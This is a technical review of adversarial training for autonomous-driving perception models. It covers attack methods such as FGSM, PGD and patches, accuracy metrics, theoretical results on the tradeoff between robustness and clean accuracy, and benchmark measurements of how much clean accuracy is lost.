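# Adversarial training of driving perception models and its effect on clean accuracy

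## How driving perception models are trained, attacked and scored

Driving perception models are neural networks that detect vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs and lanes, and estimate distances, using data from a car's cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Small, deliberate changes to the input can cause these networks to make serious errors. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on inputs altered to fool it. This protects the network to a degree but often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Different kinds of study are needed to determine how much accuracy is lost, whether a mismatch between training data and road data explains the loss, and whether more realistic training data would avoid it.

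Standard training, which uses only ordinary labelled data, is the baseline throughout. People mark the objects in each image, the network makes a prediction, a loss function measures the error, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it. Few detectors are trained from scratch. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a backbone extracts general image features and further modules turn those features into boxes and classes. Engineers pre-train the backbone on a large classification dataset and then fine-tune the whole detector on the detection data.

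### Tasks and scores

An object detector must predict a box and a class for every object in an image. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning*, a 2023 survey, describes how detectors are scored. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that a predicted box and a true box share, divided by the area they cover together. A prediction counts as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold, typically 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Each box also has a confidence value, so the scorer can add boxes from most to least confident and plot precision against recall. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes.

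If a test set contains five cars and a detector finds all five with no false alarms, precision is 1 at every level of recall, and AP is 1. If the detector misses one car, recall stops at 0.8. The older Pascal VOC rule averages precision at eleven recall levels (0, 0.1 and so on up to 1). Precision is 1 at the first nine and 0 at the last two, so AP falls to 9/11, or 0.82. If pedestrians are the only other class and their AP is 1, mAP falls to 0.91. A miss lowers AP more in a rare class. For example, missing one of two cyclists reduces AP for cyclists to 6/11, or 0.55. AP also depends on how the detector ranks its detections by confidence. If it finds four of the five cars and raises one false alarm, AP stays at 0.82 when the false alarm ranks last but falls to 0.65 when it ranks first.

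Scores computed under different rules are not comparable. The COCO rule averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which penalises loose boxes, whereas AP50 uses only the 0.5 threshold. Sign recognition is sometimes part of detection and sometimes done by a separate classifier, for which plain accuracy is enough.

LiDAR detectors place boxes in three dimensions, where IoU works badly for small objects. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) point out in *nuScenes*, a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, that a slightly misplaced box around a pedestrian may not overlap the true box. They instead match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, and average AP over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still uses this protocol, together with the nuScenes detection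 score, which gives half its weight to mAP and half to errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes.

Segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road, sky or person. The Cityscapes benchmark, from *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016), computes IoU for each class by dividing the number of correct pixels by the sum of correct, wrongly added and missed pixels. The mean over its 19 classes is mIoU. Cordts and colleagues warn that large objects dominate this score. A model can miss a distant pedestrian entirely while barely lowering its mIoU.

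Monocular depth estimation predicts a distance for each pixel from a single image. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a cheap alternative to LiDAR. Two common scores, both in *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025), are the absolute relative error, where lower is better, and δ1, the share of pixels whose predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. For a car 40 metres away, any prediction from 32 to 50 metres falls within the δ1 threshold.

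### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model errs while the correct answer stays the same. In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by maximising the network's error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

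An attack must leave the correct answer unchanged, so the size of the change has to be limited. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, usually the largest change an attacker may make to any one pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. With ε = 8, each colour value can move by about 3% of its range. (This is an ℓ∞ limit; an ℓ2 limit restricts the overall size of the change across all pixels.) A budget can be too large to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

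*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that deep networks behave linearly enough for tiny changes to many inputs to add up to a large change in the output. In a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even when each change is too small to see. One nuScenes camera image, at 1600 by 900 pixels in three colours, has 4.3 million inputs.

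An attacker may want one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists attacks on sign recognition, vehicle detection, LiDAR perception and lane segmentation, so all the main perception tasks can be attacked.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues build the aim of adversarial training from two nested problems. The inner one finds the worst loss, W, that any permitted change to an image can cause:

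$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The outer one looks for the weights that make this worst loss as small as possible on average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\; W(\theta, x, y)$$

Here x is an image from the data distribution D, y is its label, θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, and S is the set of changes δ that the budget permits. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change that increases the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes standard training.

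The permitted changes always include no change at all (δ = 0), so the worst-case loss can never be lower than the loss on the clean image. A network with a worst-case loss near zero would therefore do well on clean images too, so the formula itself does not require sacrificing clean accuracy. In practice, the worst-case loss stays well above zero, by an amount that depends partly on the network's size. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks, which could learn the task well from ordinary images, gave the same answer to every image when trained against a strong attack.

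Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does it in a single move:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Suppose a training photograph shows a stop sign and the perturbation budget is 8, so each colour value can change by at most 8. The trainer runs the photograph through the network, computes the loss, and uses backpropagation to find whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of this gradient and changes every value by the full 8, so 120 becomes 128 or 112. The trainer then runs the altered photograph through the network, still labelled "stop sign", and updates the weights to lower the loss on it. For the next batch, the trainer computes new perturbations using the updated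 weights. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and altered images equal weight in the loss, while Mądry and colleagues trained only on the altered images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller moves and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is α, and Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, from a random starting point within the budget. If the random start moves the value 120 from the earlier example to 123, two upward steps take it to 125 and then 127. A third would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. If the sign of the gradient then flips, the next step takes the value down to 126. After the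 seventh step, the trainer updates the weights as with FGSM. Each update takes eight forward and backward passes instead of the one in standard training, which is why Li and colleagues chose a variant for detectors that reuses gradients to reduce computation.

PGD's extra computation is hard to avoid. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large perturbation budgets learned to handle FGSM's narrow range of perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. Theory also gives some support for training with PGD. By Danskin's theorem, a weight update computed at the exact worst case also lowers the min-max objective. But networks don't meet the theorem's smoothness conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so the stronger evidence is experimental, in that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

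A detector's loss is the sum of a classification term and a box-position term. An attacker can target either or both, so detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers.

### Three kinds of training data

The attacks described so far make small pixel changes across the whole image. In *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) call these on-signal attacks and argue that anyone who can edit the camera's signal already has complete access to the system, which makes the problem one of computer security. Researchers use pixel changes mostly to probe and improve models. They are convenient because they can be applied to any labelled image and a single number limits the size of the change.

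Physical attacks use patches or objects that an outsider could place on a street. An adversarial patch is a printable pattern that can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so its budget limits how many pixels change (the ℓ0 norm), not how much each one changes. Cheng and colleagues explain that real attacks need such strong patterns to work outdoors, where distance, viewing angle and lighting vary. A patch can make a model miss an object, detect one that is not there, or read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The LiDAR equivalent is a solid object with an optimised shape. Training on these attacks involves pasting or projecting them into driving images, approximating how they would look from the car.

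Synthetic scenes are whole images, videos or LiDAR sweeps that software renders, generates or edits. They don't have to stay close to an original photograph, so there is no ε. Their content can vary in many ways, such as the weather, the road layout or a lorry stopped across a junction. If a search or an optimiser picks that content to make the model fail, the result is an adversarial scene. Such scenes can depict events that happen on roads, unlike a pattern of tiny pixel changes. But their images may differ from what a real sensor records (the domain gap), and realistic scenes take substantial resources to produce. Cheng and colleagues considered training on altered 3D objects but chose flat boards, partly because 3D objects need a high-fidelity simulator and a powerful rendering engine.

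### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a statistical difference between the training data and the data a model is used on. The probability of an image x with label y is P(x) · P(y | x), and a shift can change either factor.

When only P(x) changes, the inputs differ but the rule for labelling them stays the same. Cityscapes contains a mild natural example. Cordts and colleagues found that a segmentation network scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set, and they suspected that the soft light of cloudy autumn days was the reason. Their check supported this, as the score was 4.5 points higher on cold-weather images and 0.9 points lower on warm ones. Training specifically for either condition improved results on that condition but not on the balanced test set. Shifts between datasets can reduce accuracy much more. In *ROVR-Open-Dataset*,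 depth networks trained on KITTI, an older collection from Karlsruhe, are much less accurate on the new recordings.

A change in P(y | x) means that the right answer for a given input has changed, and in training data this usually comes from bad labels. Adversarial training can cause it because the trainer alters the image but keeps the old label. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to a labeller that "copies labels from nearby points". The copied label is nearly always still correct at ε = 8, but it is wrong for the uniform grey image. It would also be wrong if a patch completely covered a pedestrian whom the annotation still lists, or if a generated street scene left out the labelled cyclist. A network trained on enough of these mislabelled images learns to report objects that the image does not show.

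Adversarial training always makes the training inputs less natural to some extent. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that ordinary data augmentation shifts or crops images in ways the test set is likely to contain, while adversarial examples are inputs "unlikely to occur naturally". Adversarial training can also make labels wrong, depending on the perturbation budget or the quality of the generator. More realistic inputs might fix the first problem but would not correct wrong labels, so a study that attributes a loss of accuracy to "distribution shift" has to establish whether the inputs or the labels changed.

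### Measuring the loss

Clean accuracy is performance on ordinary, unattacked test data, in whatever metric the task uses. The clean accuracy loss is the clean accuracy of a model given standard training minus that of the same architecture after robust training. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 points. (With an error metric such as absolute relative error, the subtraction runs the other way.)

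Papers often leave out the baseline, the clean accuracy of a comparable model trained without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the example of a robust model with 84% clean accuracy. Without a baseline, a reader cannot tell whether robust training lowered accuracy by 2 points or 10. The choice of baseline matters nearly as much. For 38 robust models on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10, Bunzel found a mean gap of 29.5 points to the best published model and 17.5 points to a model with a matched architecture. Much of the larger gap reflects better architectures and extra data rather than adversarial training. Most of the architecture matches were approximate; for the ten models whose exact architecture had a known score, the gap was 14.0 points. A careful comparison also holds the pre-training, training data and image resolution fixed.

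Robust accuracy is performance on inputs altered by a stated attack of a stated strength, and it needs the same care. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues at ε = 8, an adversarially trained network scored 86.0% on PGD examples made against an ordinarily trained copy of the network. When attacked directly, it scored 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. The network can therefore look nearly immune or mediocre, depending on which score is quoted.

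Li and colleagues retested AARD, a defended object detector with a reported AP50 of 41.5 under attack at ε = 8. When they kept the same attack budget and changed only the PGD step size, from ε to ε/4, AP50 fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended detector. AARD's clean AP50 was 75.4, against 76.2 for standard training. It lost so little clean accuracy because it provided no real defense. Any report of robustness without a loss of clean accuracy should first raise the suspicion that the defense does not work.

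Nearly all the images a car processes on the road are unattacked, so even a small loss of clean accuracy matters. The six cameras used for the nuScenes dataset, each recording 12 frames a second, produce about 260,000 images an hour, and an average annotated moment in the dataset contains 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians. A model that misses slightly more of these vehicles and pedestrians does so all day, in every car that runs it. Suppose adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 40. Average accuracy over all frames then improves only if more than about one frame in twenty is under attack, which is far above the rate on any ordinary street. This average is a crude guide, because an attacker would choose the place where an error does most harm, and a patch on a sign affects every car that passes.

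## What mathematical models say about whether accuracy must fall

Mądry and colleagues' network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but measurements like this cannot show whether a better method would have lost none. With a mathematical model, theorists can choose the data distribution and prove either that every possible classifier loses accuracy on it or that some classifier loses none. Nobody knows the distribution of driving images, so a proof applies to driving models only to the extent that its assumptions hold for those images.

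### A distribution on which accuracy must fall

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1.

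With p = 0.95, d = 100 and η = 0.3, a single weak feature has the right sign only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 weak features has mean 0.3y and standard deviation 0.1, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average errs only when noise shifts it more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction. Its clean accuracy is 99.9%, compared with 95% for a classifier that uses only the strong feature.

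An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.6 can subtract 0.6y from each weak feature, which moves their average from 0.3y to −0.3y. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.6 cannot reverse its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 97.7% | 0.1% |
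| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A cleverer combination of the features does not escape the problem. Let u be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and v its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its clean error is

$$e = p\,u + (1-p)\,v$$

The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class. An attacked input with a right strong feature therefore looks just like a clean input of the other class with a wrong one. The classifier gets the attacked input right whenever it would get that clean input wrong, which happens with probability v. If the strong feature is wrong, the same argument gives u. Accuracy under this attack, R, is then

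$$R = p\,v + (1-p)\,u \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

where the inequality holds because p is at least one half. At p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. The strong feature alone, at 95% for both, meets the bound exactly. More data would not help, because the bound covers every classifier, including one built with full knowledge of the distribution.

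Tsipras and colleagues also proved how training behaves in this model, for a linear classifier and slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d). Standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training puts no weight on the weak features, so its clean and robust accuracy are both p. This solution is sensible, but it lowers clean accuracy.

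The loss of clean accuracy depends on the perturbation budget, ε. The theorem applies only when ε is at least 2η. At ε = 0.1 in the table, the average of the weak features still outperforms the strong feature under attack, so there is no reason to abandon them. But 2η can be very small when there are many weak features, because η need only be about 3/√d for their average to work, where d is the number of weak features. With 4.3 million of them, the number of input values in a nuScenes camera image, a budget of 0.003 would be enough for the theorem to apply.

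This proof shows that accuracy must fall for one invented distribution, but only that it could fall for photographs. The supporting evidence is modest. On handwritten fives and sevens, Tsipras and colleagues found that after standard training, a linear classifier used even pixels barely correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training removed all weight from pixels whose correlation was below a threshold set by the perturbation budget. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still cites this explanation, along with later work on features that predict well but break under small changes.

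For a driving model, p would be the accuracy that robust cues alone can support. If a pedestrian's outline is enough to identify them nearby but not at 80 metres, where it covers a few pixels, then p is lower for distant pedestrians and the mathematical model predicts a larger loss of clean accuracy on them. In the example, the robust classifier loses about 20 points at p = 0.8 instead of 5. A detector's average score could hide the difference between near and distant pedestrians.

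### The same example as a distribution shift

The example can also be read as a mismatch between training and test data. Tsipras and colleagues do not make the following calculation, but it needs only their model. Suppose a share λ of the training examples have their weak features flipped, as the attacker would flip them, and keep their labels. The average link between a weak feature and the label becomes

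$$(1-\lambda)\,\eta + \lambda\,(-\eta) = (1-2\lambda)\,\eta$$

Flipping a quarter of the examples reduces the correlation from 0.3 to 0.15, and flipping half reduces it to zero. The correlation in the clean test data is still 0.3.

Training should produce a classifier that relies on the strong feature well before half the examples are flipped. In clean data, the strong feature and the weak average disagree on about 5% of examples, and the weak average is nearly always right on those. In flipped data, they disagree on about 95%, and the strong feature is nearly always right. Once λ, the share of flipped examples, passes 5%, most disagreements come from flipped examples, so the best classifier for the training mix follows the strong feature, and clean accuracy drops to 95%. If a fixed shift flipped every example, the best classifier would learn to predict the opposite of what the weak features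 indicate in clean data, and its clean accuracy would be 0.1%. Adversarial training avoids this because it recomputes the attack whenever the model changes.

Flipping the inputs changes P(x), because the features disagree more often, and P(y | x), because the most likely label when they disagree is reversed. Each flipped input is still realistic, since it looks like an ordinary example of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A filter that rejected implausible inputs would therefore accept it. In this model, more realistic training data would not recover the lost accuracy.

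In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, Yi, Lai and Li (2026) instead attribute the loss of clean accuracy to unrealistic inputs. Real images lie near a low-dimensional surface, the data manifold, and a perturbation has one part along that surface and another pointing away from it. They argue that training on large changes away from the surface distorts the decision boundary. This mechanism and the flipped features could both operate at once. Staying near the surface would help with the first, while the second calls for a smaller perturbation budget or different labels.

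As the share of altered images in training rises, clean accuracy falls more gradually in real networks than in the example. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, Tsipras and colleagues measured 92.2% clean accuracy after standard training, 84.7% when half of each batch was adversarial and 79.6% when all of it was. Making half of each batch adversarial therefore caused 7.5 points of the 12.6-point drop, whereas in the example it would have caused the full drop. The remedy of Yi and colleagues leaves half of each batch unaltered, which is likely to raise clean accuracy somewhat by itself, so a fair test would compare it with leaving a random half unaltered.

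### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error, the share of inputs on which some permitted change produces a wrong answer, into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error is the error rate on clean inputs. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. In the example above, nearly all of the averaging classifier's robust error is boundary error, while the strong-feature classifier has 5% natural error and no boundary error.

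The split of robust error into natural error and boundary error holds for any classifier on any data, and it allows both parts to be zero. To show that they can conflict, Zhang and colleagues use a line divided into strips of width ε, the farthest an attack can move a point, with the two classes alternating from strip to strip. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but the strips are so narrow that an attack can push any point across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but attacks don't raise its error because it has no boundary to cross.

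Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')) \right]$$

Here x′ is any version of x within the budget. The left-hand term rewards correct answers on clean images. The other penalises the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and the altered image, whatever the label, and β sets its weight. (The paper writes 1/λ for β.)

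As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because MNIST is easier. Whatever the reason, the loss can vary widely between datasets, so we can't estimate the loss on road scenes from the loss on CIFAR-10.

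*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) builds on an earlier proof that adversarial training is equivalent to standard training plus a penalty on total variation, which for a classifier is roughly the length of its decision boundary. Where the true boundary winds, the penalty favours a straighter one that misclassifies some clean inputs. In the extreme case of the alternating strips, the penalty removes the boundary altogether.

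A similar split works for monocular depth estimation, although it has no decision boundary. The error on an altered image is at most the error on the clean image plus the change in the prediction, and a trainer can penalise that change as TRADES does. The penalty does no harm if the alteration leaves the correct depth unchanged. In a detector, the split applies separately to each box's class and position.

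### Too few training examples

Both constructions make the attack large enough to erase real differences between the classes. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) object in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that attacks on images are normally too small to do this. People give the altered picture the same label, so a human observer is a classifier that is both robust and accurate. Tsipras and colleagues point out, however, that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile cues that people ignore. The human example therefore shows that robust accuracy can reach human level, but not whether a network could keep the accuracy it has beyond that.

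Raghunathan and colleagues show that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when a perfect robust predictor exists. In their task, the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, so the true function is a staircase. Most inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie slightly to either side. With 40 training examples, standard training fits a straight line, which is nearly right almost everywhere. Adversarial training forces the curve to be flat around each training example, and the resulting curve is wrong at whole numbers missing from the training set. The training problem is convex, so a poor optimiser cannot be the cause of the lower accuracy. With 25,000 examples, the robust curve is close to the true staircase and more accurate than the line. If the true function is flat, the robust predictor is also the simple one, so adversarial training lowers clean error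 at every sample size.

A follow-up paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), proves the same effect in linear regression without noise. In a version of its three-dimensional example with numbers filled in, the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. Many rules fit this example, and the learner returns the one with the smallest weights, y = x₃. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero, the mean squared error of this rule on new data is the variance of x₁. Adding a second training example, (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is also 1, changes the learned rule to y = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃. The error is then a quarter of the summed variances of x₁ and x₂. If those variances are 1 and 9, the error rises from 1 to 2.5.

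The added label was correct, and the true rule was always among those the learner could choose. Accuracy fell because the learner spread the new information equally over x₁ and x₂, although errors involving x₂ increase test error far more. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if all input directions vary equally or if the training examples span the whole space, so enough data removes the loss in accuracy.

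There is some evidence of this on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network in the 2019 paper classified every training image correctly, clean or attacked, so its lower accuracy on clean test images was a failure to generalise. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of different sizes, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and standard training narrowed as the data grew. Concluding that it would close entirely is an extrapolation. Tsipras and colleagues saw the opposite trend, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training examples and reduced it with many.

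The size of the attack may explain why the two differ. According to the 2020 paper, Min and colleagues proved that under a weak attack the gap first grows with more data and then disappears, but under an attack strong enough to change the true answer it persists even with unlimited data. Recent theory supports both sides. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training on Gaussian mixtures leaves a fixed excess of clean error even with infinite data, except in one special case. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) find that for two Gaussian classes with limited spread, unlabelled examples can close the gap between the lower bounds on clean and robust error if their number grows with the square root of the dimension.

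Robust self-training also uses unlabelled data. A standard model, trained on the labelled images, assigns labels to a large unlabelled set, and a new model trains on both sets with clean and adversarial losses. For noiseless linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the new model's clean error never exceeds the standard model's, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data and input alterations that never change the correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the loss of clean accuracy but did not eliminate it.

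This result seems the most useful of these for driving, because cars record far more images than anyone can label. But it guarantees accuracy only relative to the standard model. If the standard model misses cyclists at night, its labels for the new images will omit them, and robust training on those labels will produce a model that misses them consistently.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue from the distance between classes in the data that the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. They call classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data they construct a classifier that is perfectly accurate against every change of size up to r. It picks the class nearest to the input. A clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other,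 so after a change of size up to r it is still at most r from its own class and at least r from any other.

They then measured how far apart the classes are in real datasets. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes still differ by 54 levels (of 255) in at least one colour value, while an attack budget of 8 requires a separation of only 16. The classes in MNIST, a set of house numbers and a reduced ImageNet were also far enough apart, after the researchers removed a few duplicate or very noisy images. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic, and point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution are not separated, because its normal distributions overlap.

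The theorem is sound, but the measurement supports it less than it appears to. Suppose someone drew 50,000 examples from the overlapping distribution above, with the same numbers. For a budget of 0.6, the sample would fail the test only if two examples of different classes differed by less than 1.2 in every feature. The chance of this is about 1 in 10²⁶ per pair, so the sample would almost certainly pass, even though accuracy provably must fall on the distribution it came from. In high dimensions, almost any finite sample looks well separated. Yang and colleagues say that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. They prove that a robust and accurate classifier exists if the full classes are separated, but their construction requires complete knowledge of those classes.

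Because they believe such classifiers exist, they looked for the problem in training. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 99.8% clean accuracy on the training images but 83.5% on test images. That gap of 16.3 points compares with 6.2 for standard training. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap. On the house numbers, one robust method's clean accuracy was 3.5 points below that of standard training without dropout, and 1.5 points below when both used it. On CIFAR-10, dropout reduced the same method's loss only from 9.9 to 8.4 points. Better generalisation therefore helps, but dropout alone does not improve it enough to eliminate the accuracy loss.

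Separation is a more doubtful assumption on the road than in a set of curated photographs. Two images of a dark street might be identical except that one contains a pedestrian in dark clothing who differs from the background by at most 16 levels in every pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can turn both into the same intermediate image, and no detector can be right about both. Depth is continuous, so strict separation is impossible, but the tolerance in the score partly makes up for this. For example, images of a car at 40 and 41 metres may be almost identical, but a prediction of 40.5 metres satisfies δ1 for both.

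### How large the model must be

A robust predictor may exist and still be beyond the reach of a small network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input. For a model with P parameters that fits n noisy examples of dimension d more closely than the noise level, they prove, up to constants and logarithmic factors, that

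$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}$$

About n parameters are enough to fit n training examples, but a smooth fit takes about nd, where d is the dimension of the input. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the minimum roughness.

The proof works by counting the functions a model can represent. When the input dimension d is high, a smooth function is nearly constant over most inputs, so a function with Lipschitz constant L has only about an exp(−nd/L²) chance of matching n random labels. A model with P parameters can represent roughly exp(P) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if P is at least about nd/L².

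The result assumes that the inputs are spread out so that smooth functions are nearly constant (isoperimetry), that the labels contain noise, and that the parameters are not extremely large. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition on the inputs, but its bound for general bounded data lacks the factor d and so does not support the argument for very large models.

Bubeck and Sellke make a rough comparison with practice, which they call highly speculative. For MNIST they predict that robustness needs between 1 and 10 million parameters, and the networks of Mądry and colleagues became robust at between 0.2 and 3 million. For ImageNet they predict 10 to 100 billion, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about 1 billion. The predictions depend on d, which should be the number of directions in which images really vary, not the number of pixels. They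 mention a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would put the threshold at 560 million parameters, a size that networks had already reached. They caution that such estimates may not measure the relevant dimension.

Under the law, a network must be large to fit its training data smoothly, but size does not guarantee a smooth fit. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, cites a type of model that stays fragile however many parameters it has. The law also does not directly address clean test accuracy, because it concerns the fit to training data. A small network forced to be smooth cannot fit all of its training data, so it will probably lose clean accuracy. This matches the results for the small networks of Mądry and colleagues, which gave the same answer for every image, but not for the CIFAR-10 network that fitted every adversarial training image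 and still lost clean accuracy. In simulated driving, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, found that larger networks did better under adversarial training, but that it still reduced their performance.

The law concerns regression with a single output, whereas depth networks predict a value for every pixel from frames that closely resemble one another. Peter extends it to inputs that depend on each other, as video frames do, and to multiple outputs. With dependent inputs, the bound keeps its form as long as there are enough of them. But the proof assumes that the statistics of the process generating them stay constant over time, and these change during a drive from a city centre to a motorway. With K outputs, the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant weakens by a factor of √K, unless the label noise is independent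 of the input. For a depth map of 1600 by 900 pixels, that factor is 1,200. Noise in measured depth usually grows with distance, so the exception is unlikely to apply, and the theory is of little use for determining how large a robust depth network has to be.

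## Benchmark measurements of the accuracy lost to pixel-level adversarial training

Theory does not establish how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy on real photographs. Most measurements of this reduction are for image classifiers. Fewer are for detectors and segmentation networks, and only a handful use road images.

### Image classifiers

The largest comparison is VanillaBench, in which Bunzel examined 186 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench scores every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, but it lists no networks with standard training. Bunzel therefore looked for standard-training scores in public model collections and in the papers that introduced each architecture. For 90 models, Bunzel found a score for the same architecture (a direct match). For another 94, nobody had published one, so Bunzel used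 the score of a related architecture (a proxy match). The remaining two have no match.

| Test set and attack budget | Robust models | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean accuracy loss, all matches | Mean loss, direct matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 98 | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
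| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 30 | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |
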